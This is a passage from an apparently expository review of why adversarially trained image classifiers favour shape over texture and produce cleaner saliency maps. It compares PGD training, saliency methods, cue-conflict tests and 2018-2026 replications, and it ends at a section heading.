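# Why Adversarially Trained Image Classifiers Favour Shape over Texture, and What Their Saliency Maps Show

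## Adversarial training, saliency maps and the question of shape or texture

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "cat" or "truck", to a picture. Most are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose settings, often millions of numbers, come from training on labelled photographs. They do well on ordinary photographs, but someone who knows the network can alter a photograph so slightly that no person notices, and the label changes from "cat" to something absurd. In adversarial training, the most widely studied defence, the trainer makes such altered pictures throughout training and adjusts the network to label them correctly.

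Adversarially trained networks differ from ordinary ones in two unintended ways. When an object's shape indicates one class and its surface texture another, they classify it by shape more often. Their saliency maps, which show the pixels that most affect the output, also look like rough drawings of the object, while those of ordinary networks look like television static. Researchers have proposed several explanations but disagree about them. Part of the difficulty is that people easily confuse resistance to attack, reliance on shape, and clean-looking maps. Each is defined and tested separately, and none implies another by definition.

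### Class scores, loss and adversarial examples

An image classifier's input is a picture x, stored as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour value of each pixel. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so x has 3,072 entries. Most work on shape and texture uses ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training photographs.

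From this list the network computes one number per class, the class score or logit, here written S_c for class c. The label is the class with the highest score. A formula known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives to the correct class y. The loss is about 0.1 when this probability is 0.9, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Training changes the network's parameters θ in many small steps that lower the average loss over the training pictures. A network trained only on unaltered pictures is called a standard network.

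Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took a correctly labelled picture, chose a wrong label, and used an optimisation procedure to search for the smallest change that would produce that label. They found such a change for every picture they tried, on every network they studied. In one set of examples, AlexNet, a leading ImageNet classifier of the time, labelled every altered photograph an ostrich, although the changes were hard to see even beside the originals. Random noise is far less effective. On handwritten digits, noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left half of the answers correct, while tailored changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to zero.

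*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a weighted sum to show why such small changes can matter so much. Suppose an attacker may shift each of n inputs by at most ε. By raising the inputs with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights, the attacker can increase the sum by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. With 3,072 inputs, an average weight size of 0.1 and an ε of 0.01, the sum increases by about 3, though no single input moves by more than a hundredth of its range. Deep networks are more complicated, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like a weighted sum for the same attack to work.

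An attack needs a limit, because an attacker free to replace the whole picture could turn a cat into an elephant. This limit is the budget ε, which is commonly measured in two ways. Under an ℓ∞ budget, no colour value may change by more than ε. Under an ℓ2 budget, the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) may not exceed ε, so the attacker can concentrate the change in a few values or spread it over many. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows a change of half the full range to one colour value, or of about 0.009 to all 3,072, but not both. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows a change of up to about 0.03 to every value at once. According to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 robust networks with standard ones, these are the usual budgets for CIFAR-10, and ℓ∞ 4/255 is the usual one for ImageNet. Older studies often used other values,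 so two networks both called "robust" may have been trained quite differently.

### Training against the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one optimisation problem with another inside it:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

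For a picture x with correct label y, the inner part of the formula finds the alteration δ, within the budget, that makes the loss L largest. The outer part finds the parameters θ that minimise the average of these worst losses. If the worst loss for a picture is small, no permitted alteration of that picture can do much harm.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the standard approach is to approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The gradient here lists how fast the loss rises as each colour value rises. For an ℓ∞ budget, PGD takes the following form, which *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) still uses.

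1. Start from a random alteration δ, with every entry between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, at x + δ.
3. Move every entry of δ by a fixed step α in whichever direction raises the loss. Only the sign of the gradient matters here.
4. Where an entry of δ has gone past ε or −ε, bring it back to the limit (this is the "projection"). Where a colour value has left the range from 0 to 1, bring that back too.
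5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then update θ to lower the loss on the altered picture with its original, correct label.

Steps 3 and 4 in symbols, with Π for the projection:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big(\delta_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta_t, y)\big)$$

For an ℓ2 budget, each step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole of δ whenever its ℓ2 norm exceeds the budget.

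The older "fast gradient sign method" of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step of size ε from the original picture. It needs much less computation than PGD, but Mądry and colleagues found that training with it at large budgets gave no resistance to PGD, because the network fitted the narrow set of pictures that the one-step attack produces. They trained their CIFAR-10 network against seven PGD steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. It labelled 87.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly, and 45.8% under a twenty-step PGD attack. To test whether PGD comes near the true worst case, they restarted it from 100,000 random points for each of a handful of pictures. The final losses lay close together with no outliers, which suggests that it does, though they conceded that the test cannot exclude an isolated peak in the loss that gradients never lead to.

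The best results have improved a good deal since then. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's comparison reaches 93.6% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks. But robust networks are still less accurate on unaltered pictures than standard networks of the same or a closely related design, by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ budget and 8.5 on ImageNet. Anyone who compares a robust network with a standard one is therefore usually also comparing a less accurate network with a more accurate one.

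### From the input gradient to a saliency map

The input gradient is the rate at which a chosen output of the network changes as each pixel changes. PGD uses this kind of gradient, calculated for the loss, to find changes to an image that increase the loss. An input gradient drawn as a picture is a saliency map.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, explained why one might read it as a measure of importance. If the class score were a plain weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel matters. A deep network is no weighted sum, but close to a given picture x it behaves approximately like one:

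$$S_c(x') \approx S_c(x) + \nabla_x S_c(x)\cdot(x'-x)$$

The input gradient ∇ₓS_c(x) takes the place of the weights. Simonyan and colleagues turned it into a map by taking absolute values and keeping the largest across the three colour channels at each pixel. Bright pixels in the map are those where a tiny change would move the score a lot.

Studies differ in the output they choose. Simonyan and colleagues used the raw score. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, used the logarithm of the class probability, and others use the loss. For the correct class the last two give the same map, since the cross-entropy loss is just minus the log-probability. The raw score gives a different one. From the softmax formula,

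$$\nabla_x \log p_c = \nabla_x S_c - \sum_k p_k \nabla_x S_k$$

so a map of the loss also contains the slopes of the competing classes. A pixel can light up in it because it counts against "dog" rather than for "cat".

How the map is displayed also matters. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) notes that a few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest, and that the map can come out almost entirely black unless these extremes are capped. Some methods multiply the gradient by the image, which tends to make the map look sharper, but a sharp edge in the image can then produce a sharp edge in the map even if the gradient has none.

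For standard networks the plain map is mostly speckle. Perhaps the network really does depend on scattered pixels. Smilkov and colleagues suspected instead that the gradient fluctuates wildly over tiny distances, and they showed a case of it. They followed the slope at one pixel along a path so short that its two ends look identical to a person, with the correct label all the way, and the slope changed significantly. Their method, SmoothGrad, is for averaging such fluctuations out. It adds random noise g_i to the picture n times and takes the mean of the resulting maps, where M_c is the plain gradient map:

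$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x+g_i), \qquad g_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

About 50 samples were enough, with a noise level σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values. The results were judged by eye, since there is no correct map to compare them with.

Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, is for dividing the output up among the pixels, which a local slope cannot do. They gave a one-input example. Let f(x) rise steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stay flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map gives the input no importance at all, although the input is the only reason that the output is 1 and not 0. Their remedy is to start from a baseline x′, for pictures usually a black one, and to average the gradient along the straight line from there to x:

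$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x'+a(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,da$$

Here F is the network's output. In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is one half, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change. In general, the values for all the pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called "completeness". The drawback is that the values depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets zero, even if it belongs to a black ball that the network has correctly recognised.

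### The cue-conflict test

Many researchers used to assume that classifiers build up from edges to parts to whole shapes. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with pictures in which shape and texture disagree. They defined shape as all the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including inner ones, and texture as an image region with the same statistics throughout, such as fur or a large heap of bottles. The distinction is not perfectly clean, because each bottle in the heap still has its own shape. This is one reason to distinguish global shape, the overall outline of an object, from local shape, the contours of its parts.

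The researchers collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, in 16 everyday categories. They kept only pictures that all four networks under test labelled correctly, so that a later failure could not be due to an unrecognisable source. They then used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another, to make five pictures for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in total. They left out of the count the 80 pictures that pair a category with itself, because the shape and texture in these do not conflict.

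The best-known example is a photograph of a cat altered to have the skin of an elephant, which a person still plainly sees as a cat. A standard ResNet-50, a widely used network design, labels the original photograph a tabby cat with 71.1% probability. It labels the altered one an Indian elephant with 63.9% probability, and no kind of cat is among its top three answers.

The shape bias of a network is a simple proportion over all the conflict pictures:

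$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{answers naming the shape class}}{\text{answers naming the shape class} + \text{answers naming the texture class}}$$

Shape bias leaves out answers that name neither the shape's class nor the texture's class. Such answers were fairly common, for people as well as networks, because many of the automatically generated pictures are hard to recognise. Shape bias therefore measures how often a network chooses shape over texture when it names one of the two, not how well it recognises shapes.

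| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The ten people in this experiment saw each picture for a fraction of a second, and their instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. Another ten were told to ignore shape and answer by texture, but they still showed a substantial shape bias.

Geirhos and colleagues then tested whether the texture bias came from the networks or from their training images. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on this "Stylized-ImageNet" had a shape bias of 81%, compared with about 22% for the same design trained on ordinary ImageNet. A control experiment confirmed that the repainting removed most of the useful texture. A network that can only use patches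 of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five predictions for 70% of ordinary ImageNet images, but for only 10% of the repainted ones.

So the preference for texture comes from the data at least as much as from the network's design. The change lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures from 76.1% to 60.2%. The new network was also more robust to most kinds of noise and distortion, but this is different from resisting PGD. Its training involved no attacks, so a high shape bias alone doesn't show that a network is adversarially robust.

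### The first reports of meaningful gradients

As early as 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues remarked that the weights of their adversarially trained digit classifier had become "more localized and interpretable". The present debate began when Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, plotted the gradient of the loss for standard and adversarially trained networks. They used handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a reduced ImageNet with broad animal classes such as dog, bird and insect. The standard networks' gradients looked like noise, while those of the adversarially trained networks followed edges and other features that a person would pick out. Tsipras and colleagues only scaled the gradients and clipped the extremes, so the difference cannot be due to SmoothGrad or a similar method.

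In their second and perhaps more striking demonstration, they ran PGD with a budget far larger than the one in training, large enough to make the changes plainly visible. This produced a noisy version of the original picture on a standard network, but on a robust network it often produced something that looked like a member of another class. The altered picture can be viewed directly, which avoids the worry about how to display a saliency map. It is hardly independent evidence, though, because the attack only follows the same input gradient repeatedly.

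Tsipras and colleagues argued that adversarial training makes a network ignore tiny changes in pixels, as people do, so the features it learns should come closer to those of human vision. Their argument does not mention shape. They described the experiments as "only exploratory" and credited Ross and Doshi-Velez with an earlier, similar result from gradient regularisation, which is training with a penalty on the size of the input gradient. Two years later a review, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), still found that claims of agreement with human perception rested mostly on looking at pictures. It also pointed out that networks made robust by other methods show the same effect, which suggests that the cause is broader than PGD training.

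There are four main explanations for why adversarially trained networks favour shape and have clean saliency maps. Zhang and Zhu hold that adversarial training shifts a network's reliance from texture to shape, and that its maps show contours because the network uses them. A second view is that training discards fine detail that a small change to the image can overturn, leaving shape; Tsipras and colleagues had a toy model along these lines. A third is that adversarial training implicitly penalises the input gradient, which produces clean maps regardless of how the network uses shape. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) represents the fourth view, that the gradients of robust networks follow the distribution of real images, most closely at intermediate levels of robustness. Researchers disagree about which explanation fits the cases where their predictions differ, whether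 the preference networks show on images with conflicting shape and texture is a preference for shape, and whether a clean map shows what the network relies on. On the last question, Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training makes maps sparser but can also make them change more when the output hardly changes.

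## The case that adversarially trained networks rely on shape

Zhang and Zhu offer the most direct explanation, which is that the clean saliency maps show the shapes the network uses. They thought that this reliance on shape also partly explains the robustness, since in their tests the networks that best resisted attack tended to be least affected by the loss of texture.

We can test whether adversarially trained networks rely on shape without using saliency maps, by altering images that a network labels correctly. A network that relies on shape should keep more of its correct answers than one that relies on texture when we destroy the texture but keep the shapes, and fewer when we destroy the shapes but keep the texture. Both tests are needed because a network that simply coped better with odd images would do better in both, and a generally weaker network would do worse in both.

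### Eleven networks and a less accurate control

Zhang and Zhu used three collections of photographs: CIFAR-10; Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and pictures of 64 by 64 pixels; and Caltech-256, which has 30,607 photographs in 257 categories at a much higher resolution. On each collection they trained 11 networks of the same design, ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. They trained nine of these adversarially: four with PGD and ℓ∞ budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, three with PGD and ℓ2 budgets, and two with the one-step fast gradient sign method. They trained the other two only on unaltered pictures. One was a standard network, and the other was a much less accurate control that they called "underfitting".

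The underfitted network is a useful control because adversarial training lowers accuracy. On Caltech-256 the standard network labelled 83.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly, and the adversarially trained ones between 66% and 79%. If an adversarially trained network does badly on pictures with scrambled shapes, it might rely on shape, or it might just be a weaker classifier that any disturbance throws off. The underfitted network's accuracy was 69.0%, in the same range as the adversarially trained networks, but it got every picture wrong under a PGD attack with a budget of 8/255. Low accuracy may therefore explain a weakness that it shares with the adversarially trained networks, but a weakness that only they have must have another cause.

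Zhang and Zhu also adjusted the score so that every network started from 100%. They took only the test pictures that a network labelled correctly before the transformation and counted how many it still labelled correctly afterwards. This correction is imperfect because a weaker network's correct answers probably include a larger share of easy pictures, which may also be easier to label correctly after a transformation.

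The Caltech-256 and Tiny ImageNet networks started from the weights of a network already trained on ordinary ImageNet, so adversarial training had to change networks that probably already leaned towards texture. This affects how far the results generalise.

### Saliency maps of altered pictures

For the visual comparison, Zhang and Zhu computed SmoothGrad maps from 100 noisy copies of each picture. They did this for the original, a "saturated" version with nearly every pixel value pushed to either end of its range, and a "stylised" version repainted as in Stylized-ImageNet.

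The adversarially trained network's maps were sparse and followed the object's contours in all three versions of the images. The standard network's maps were noisy throughout, even for a photograph of a dog that saturation had reduced almost to pure black and white, making the dog's outline very prominent. The researchers judged that the standard network's maps failed completely to pick out the object in the stylised pictures.

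Zhang and Zhu reached the same conclusion from plain gradient maps, so the difference does not seem to be a product of SmoothGrad, which reduces noise in maps. The plain maps were noisier for all the networks, especially the standard and underfitted ones, so a loss of accuracy alone does not seem to make a map less noisy.

The researchers judged these saliency maps by eye. The shape view predicts maps that follow contours, but rival explanations also predict tidy maps, so the accuracy tests are better evidence.

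### Removing texture, and then removing shape

Stylising replaces a picture's local texture with brushwork but keeps its large-scale layout. On stylised Caltech-256 pictures, the standard network kept 16.8% of its correct answers and the underfitted network 9.8%, while the nine adversarially trained networks kept between 19.8% and 22.5%. On stylised Tiny ImageNet, the figures were 7.3% for the standard network, 7.2% for the underfitted one, and 15.1% to 21.1% for the adversarially trained ones.

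On Caltech-256, the adversarially trained networks scored only three to six percentage points higher than the standard network on stylised pictures. This lead would not be very impressive by itself, but the control suggests that lower accuracy reduces the score on such pictures, and the adversarially trained networks scored higher despite their lower accuracy.

All these scores are low, however. Even the best network mislabelled more than three quarters of the pictures that it had labelled correctly before the repainting. Its score of 22% is well above the 0.4% or so that guessing among 257 categories would give, but one would expect a network that classified reliably by outline to score much higher. Some of the loss may come from the repainting, which can blur outlines as well as replace textures.

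The gain on stylised pictures also does not grow with the budget. On Caltech-256, the network trained with the smallest ℓ∞ budget, 1/255, kept 22.1% of its answers on stylised pictures, and the one trained with 8/255 kept 19.8%, although their accuracies under an attack of 8/255 were 1.7% and 31.2%. On Tiny ImageNet, the two networks trained with the one-step method had almost no resistance to that attack but kept 15.1% and 20.2% of their answers on stylised pictures. A little adversarial training seems to be enough for this effect, and a network can show it without resisting strong attacks.

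Saturation removes texture in a different way. For a pixel value v between 0 and 1 and a saturation level p, the new value is

$$v' = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{sign}(2v-1)\,|2v-1|^{2/p}$$

At level p = 2 the image doesn't change. Higher levels move pixel values towards 0 or 1, so a pixel of 0.6 becomes about 0.83 at level 8 and 0.998 at level 1024. This removes soft gradations, including much of the texture of fur or bark, and sharpens the edges between light and dark regions. Levels below 2 move values towards 0.5, until the picture is plain grey.

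The differences were much larger here. At level 1024 on Caltech-256, the standard network kept 20.0% of its correct answers and the underfitted one 23.1%, while the adversarially trained networks kept 34.8% to 51.9%. On CIFAR-10, the standard network kept 31.1%, the underfitted one 26.1%, and the adversarially trained networks 41.8% to 64.6%. This time the budget mattered, with the Caltech-256 score rising steadily from 34.8% to 51.9% as the ℓ∞ budget increased from 1/255 to 8/255. When Zhang and Zhu reduced the saturation instead, the advantage largely disappeared. At level 0.25, all 11 Caltech-256 networks kept between 28% and 33%, so adversarial training had not made them more robust in general.

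To remove the overall outline but keep the texture within each patch, Zhang and Zhu cut each picture into a grid of 2 by 2, 4 by 4 or 8 by 8 patches and shuffled them. With a 4 by 4 grid on Caltech-256, the standard network kept 51.5% of its correct answers, while the adversarially trained ones kept only 20.1% to 35.0%.

This result is weaker evidence for reliance on shape than it first appears, because the underfitted control network kept only 33.4%. Low accuracy alone can therefore explain a good part of the gap, and all of it for the network trained with the smallest ℓ∞ budget. The networks trained with larger budgets did fall well below the control. With an 8 by 8 grid, every network kept 11% or less, which left little to compare.

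The fairest comparison is between the underfitted network and the network trained with an ℓ2 budget of 8, because they are almost equally accurate on unaltered Caltech-256 pictures.

| Caltech-256 pictures | Standard | Underfitted | Adversarially trained (ℓ2 budget 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered (all test pictures) | 83.3% | 69.0% | 69.8% |
| Stylised | 16.8% | 9.8% | 21.6% |
| Saturated, level 1024 | 20.0% | 23.1% | 49.3% |
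| Shuffled, 4 by 4 | 51.5% | 33.4% | 22.2% |

The adversarially trained network keeps about twice as many answers as the equally accurate control when texture is removed from the images, and about a third fewer when shape is removed. We would expect this pattern if the network relies on shape, and a general difference in quality between the two networks cannot easily explain it.

### The same question on ImageNet

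The result would not necessarily carry over to ImageNet. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, pointed out that ImageNet includes about 150 four-legged species, and the texture of their coats should help a network tell them apart. Other researchers had also found robust networks very useful for generating realistic textures, which seems odd if such networks rely little on texture.

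Chen and colleagues compared standard and adversarially trained versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. For adversarial training, they used PGD with seven steps of size 0.5 and an ℓ2 budget of 3. They then tested all six networks on the 1,200 cue-conflict images made by Geirhos and colleagues. Each network classified between 669 and 877 of the images as one of the two conflicting classes.

For the other tests they altered ordinary ImageNet photographs. They improved on Zhang and Zhu's scoring by using only photographs that both the standard and the adversarially trained version of a design had labelled correctly, so that both networks were tested on the same pictures. This left about 17,700 to 27,300 photographs, depending on the design. Each cell in the table gives the standard network's result first and the adversarially trained network's second.

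| Test (all in %) | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all unaltered pictures | 56.5 → 39.8 | 69.8 → 43.6 | 76.1 → 57.9 |
| Shape bias | 26.4 → 65.3 | 25.1 → 65.6 | 22.2 → 70.4 |
| Scrambled | 34.6 → 16.9 | 49.7 → 31.2 | 58.0 → 34.5 |
| Stylised | 6.3 → 9.1 | 13.7 → 12.5 | 10.7 → 15.6 |
| Black-and-white | 20.1 → 35.3 | 43.5 → 44.6 | 17.0 → 53.9 |
| Silhouettes | 7.7 → 9.3 | 10.2 → 24.1 | 4.0 → 22.3 |
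| Common corruptions | 35.1 → 44.9 | 58.3 → 38.8 | 56.9 → 48.8 |

Adversarial training raised shape bias by a large and very similar amount in all three network designs, from an average of about 25% to about 67%. The exact figures are less reliable than the increase, since AlexNet's shape bias was 42.9% in the original experiment by Geirhos and colleagues but only 26.4% here. Presumably the two teams used differently trained copies of the network or scored the answers slightly differently.

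Scrambling is the same as patch-shuffling, and the figures in the table are averages over the same three grid sizes. All three robust networks lost far more accuracy than their standard partners, as expected if they rely on shape. But Chen and colleagues had no underfitted control. The Caltech-256 results suggest that a less accurate network loses more under shuffling even without adversarial training, and even when the score counts only pictures it first labelled correctly. Lower accuracy probably explains some of the drop on ImageNet too.

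The black-and-white and silhouette tests don't have this problem, because the less accurate network did better on them. For the black-and-white pictures, Chen and colleagues used software that turns a photograph into solid black and white areas and traces their boundaries. For the silhouettes, they used another network to find the object in each photograph and kept only its filled outline, which left no texture inside the object. They limited this test to the 16 broad categories of the cue-conflict pictures and accepted any answer within the right category, so "sandpiper" was correct for a bird. The robust ResNet-50 still got most of the silhouettes wrong, but it recognised 22.3% of them, compared with 4.0% for the standard one.

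The strongest results all come from ResNet-50. On black-and-white pictures GoogLeNet gained only one percentage point, and on silhouettes AlexNet gained less than two. Chen and colleagues write that the robust networks did better on all three kinds of texture-free picture, but GoogLeNet's accuracy on stylised pictures fell slightly after adversarial training, from 13.7% to 12.5%. Adversarially trained networks consistently shift towards shape on cue-conflict pictures, but their ability to recognise objects without texture varies a good deal with the design.

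The results on common corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, fit the shape view least well. Training on repainted pictures had increased both shape bias and resistance to most of these corruptions, but adversarial training improved resistance only in AlexNet. GoogLeNet fell by almost 20 percentage points and ResNet-50 by about eight.

The average for ResNet-50 combines large gains and large losses. Its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 50.9% under frosted-glass blur, and it also improved on coarse pixels and heavy compression. But it fell from 64.5% to 3.7% in fog, and from 61.5% to 3.4% with reduced contrast. Fog and low contrast make outlines fainter but leave them in place, so a network that used shape as people do should not fail so badly. The saturated and black-and-white pictures, on which robust networks do best, have very strong contrast. Perhaps shape helps these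 networks only when its edges are strong.

Chen and colleagues also looked at what individual units in the networks respond to, and Zhang and Zhu filtered fine or coarse detail out of images. These experiments bear more on why adversarial training shifts networks towards shape than on whether it does.

### Replications in 2026

More recent studies confirm the rise in shape bias. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured 12 adversarially trained ResNet-50s with different budgets and found a clear overall shift towards shape on cue-conflict pictures (p = 0.00005). The shift grows with the budget. Shape bias was 22% in their standard network and 43%, 53%, 69% and 74% in networks trained with ℓ2 budgets of 0.5, 1, 3 and 5. The 69% at a budget of 3 is very close to the 70.4% that Chen and colleagues found for the same design. Such a steady rise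 is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

Kim and colleagues dispute that the shift shows greater reliance on shape, since shape bias can also rise when a network only gets worse at recognising textures. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20% right. Kim and colleagues therefore tested shape and texture on separate pictures, and scored each network by how high it ranked the correct class among all its possible answers. On this test, the 12 networks showed no significant shift towards shape (p = 0.49). With an ℓ2 budget of 3, the shape score fell from 0.56 to about 0.50 and the texture score from 0.57 to about 0.50.

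This objection is serious, but it does not by itself overturn the earlier result. Kim and colleagues assumed from the start that adversarial training should favour neither cue, and took the lack of a shift as a sign that their test works. Their test also never uses images in which shape and texture conflict. After adversarial training, a network might recognise pure shapes no better than before and still classify an image by its shape when the texture indicates a different class.

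Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) also got a mixed result in *The Shape of Events*, where they used an adversarially trained ResNet-34 as a comparison for another training method. Trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, it had a shape bias of 57%, against 21% for the standard network. This was the highest of the nine networks they compared. Even a network trained partly on repainted pictures reached only 43%. But on pictures with most of the texture removed, the adversarially trained network did no better than the standard one, and often did worse.

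| Pictures | Standard | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 73.9% | 66.0% |
| Sketches | 23.7% | 21.3% |
| Black-and-white | 41.4% | 29.8% |
| Edges only | 10.8% | 4.4% |
| Silhouettes | 3.30% | 3.28% |

Kihara and colleagues concluded that adversarial training suppresses a network's use of texture without teaching it to use shape. This conflicts with Chen and colleagues' results, most sharply on black-and-white pictures, where the adversarially trained ResNet-50 was three times as accurate as the standard one.

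Part of the disagreement comes from the scoring. Kihara and colleagues scored every test picture, including those that the robust network could not label even when unaltered, so its lower general accuracy lowers its scores. Dividing each score by the network's accuracy on unaltered pictures removes the gap on sketches and puts the robust network slightly ahead on silhouettes. The robust network remains behind on black-and-white pictures and edges.

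The standard ResNet-34 was also trained differently, with 120 passes through the data and random changes to colour and texture, while the robust one had 50 passes without those changes. This training could easily help the standard network with unusual pictures. The two teams also made their black-and-white pictures differently, and the standard ResNet-50 scored only 17.0% on Chen and colleagues' version, which left a lot of room for improvement. The large gain they reported may therefore depend on how they prepared the pictures.

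Colour is a further complication because the cue-conflict test does not score it separately. When Kihara and colleagues converted the test pictures to grey, the standard network's accuracy fell by 11 percentage points and the robust network's by 17. They suggest that a network that can no longer depend on fine texture may rely more on both colour and shape.

Standard networks may not rely mainly on texture to begin with. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed one cue at a time instead of setting cues against each other, and found that standard networks rely mainly on local shape. If they are right, adversarial training may change which kinds of shape a classifier uses more than it shifts the classifier from texture to shape.

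Across these studies, adversarial training makes networks classify by shape more often when shape and texture conflict. Taken together, the results of Zhang and Zhu and of Chen and colleagues also show that robust networks usually keep more of their correct answers than standard networks do when texture is removed, and fewer when shape is removed. None of these measurements uses a gradient, so they are independent of the saliency maps, and they agree with what the maps suggest. However, this agreement concerns each network's overall behaviour. Neither team tested whether the contours in a particular image's saliency map determined its label.

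## The case that shape is what remains when fragile detail is removed

The formula for adversarial training has no term for shape, but the training may still push a network towards shape just by removing other cues, without adding any knowledge of shape. A cue that a permitted alteration can reverse misleads the network during adversarial training, because the attack will usually reverse it. If texture supplies many of these fragile cues and outlines supply few, a network that stops using them will choose shape over texture more often, even if it recognises shapes no better than before. Kihara and colleagues came to much the same conclusion.

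This explanation holds only if ordinary photographs contain useful but fragile cues, and those cues lie mostly in texture. There is strong evidence that such cues exist, but weaker evidence that they are mostly texture.

### One strong cue and a hundred weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues put the argument in its simplest form with an invented task that involves no pictures. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal chance. One strong cue, x₁, equals the label with probability p and is its opposite otherwise. Each of d weak cues is a random number whose average leans slightly towards the label:

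$$x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

Suppose p is 0.95, η is 0.3, and there are 100 weak cues. A single weak cue has the right sign only 62% of the time, because its noise is more than three times as large as its lean. Averaging all 100 divides the noise by 10 but leaves the lean at 0.3. The lean is then three times as large as the noise, so the average has the right sign about 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained only for accuracy will therefore depend heavily on the weak cues.

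An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.6 can move each cue by at most 0.6. The attacker shifts every weak cue by 0.6 against the label, which turns a lean of 0.3 into a lean of −0.3. The strong cue can only fall from 1 to 0.4, or rise from −1 to −0.4, so its sign stays the same.

| Cue used | Correct without attack | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Strong cue | 95% | 95% |
| One weak cue | 62% | 38% |
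| Average of 100 weak cues | 99.9% | 0.1% |

A budget of 0.6 is not small compared with noise of size 1, but the attacker needs a smaller budget as the number of weak cues grows. With 10,000 weak cues, a lean of 0.03 gives the same 99.9% accuracy, and a budget of 0.06 reverses it. A typical ImageNet network takes about 150,000 colour values as input.

No other way of combining the cues avoids this problem. Tsipras and colleagues proved that when p is 0.95, a classifier that errs on a fraction δ of unaltered examples can be right on at most 19δ of attacked ones. An accuracy of 99% thus allows at most 19% under attack, and 96% allows at most 76%. A classifier can exceed 95% accuracy only by overruling the strong cue when that cue is wrong. But an attacked example, with its strong cue right and its weak cues reversed, looks just like an unaltered example of the other class whose strong cue is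 wrong, so the classifier overrules the strong cue there too and gets the answer wrong.

They also proved, for a slightly larger lean (0.4 with 100 weak cues), that a linear classifier trained against the worst case ignores the weak cues and has an accuracy of p, here 95%, whether or not it is attacked, for any attack budget below 1. This would also explain why robust networks are less accurate on unaltered pictures.

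Tsipras and colleagues saw something similar on handwritten digits. A standard linear classifier gave weight even to pixels weakly related to the label, while the robust one ignored all pixels whose relation to the label fell below a certain strength. Removing the weakly related pixels and then training normally, without attacks, was enough to produce a robust classifier.

To apply the model to photographs, we have to assume that an outline behaves like the strong cue and texture behaves like the many weak ones, because the model doesn't include shapes or textures.

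### Robust and non-robust features in photographs

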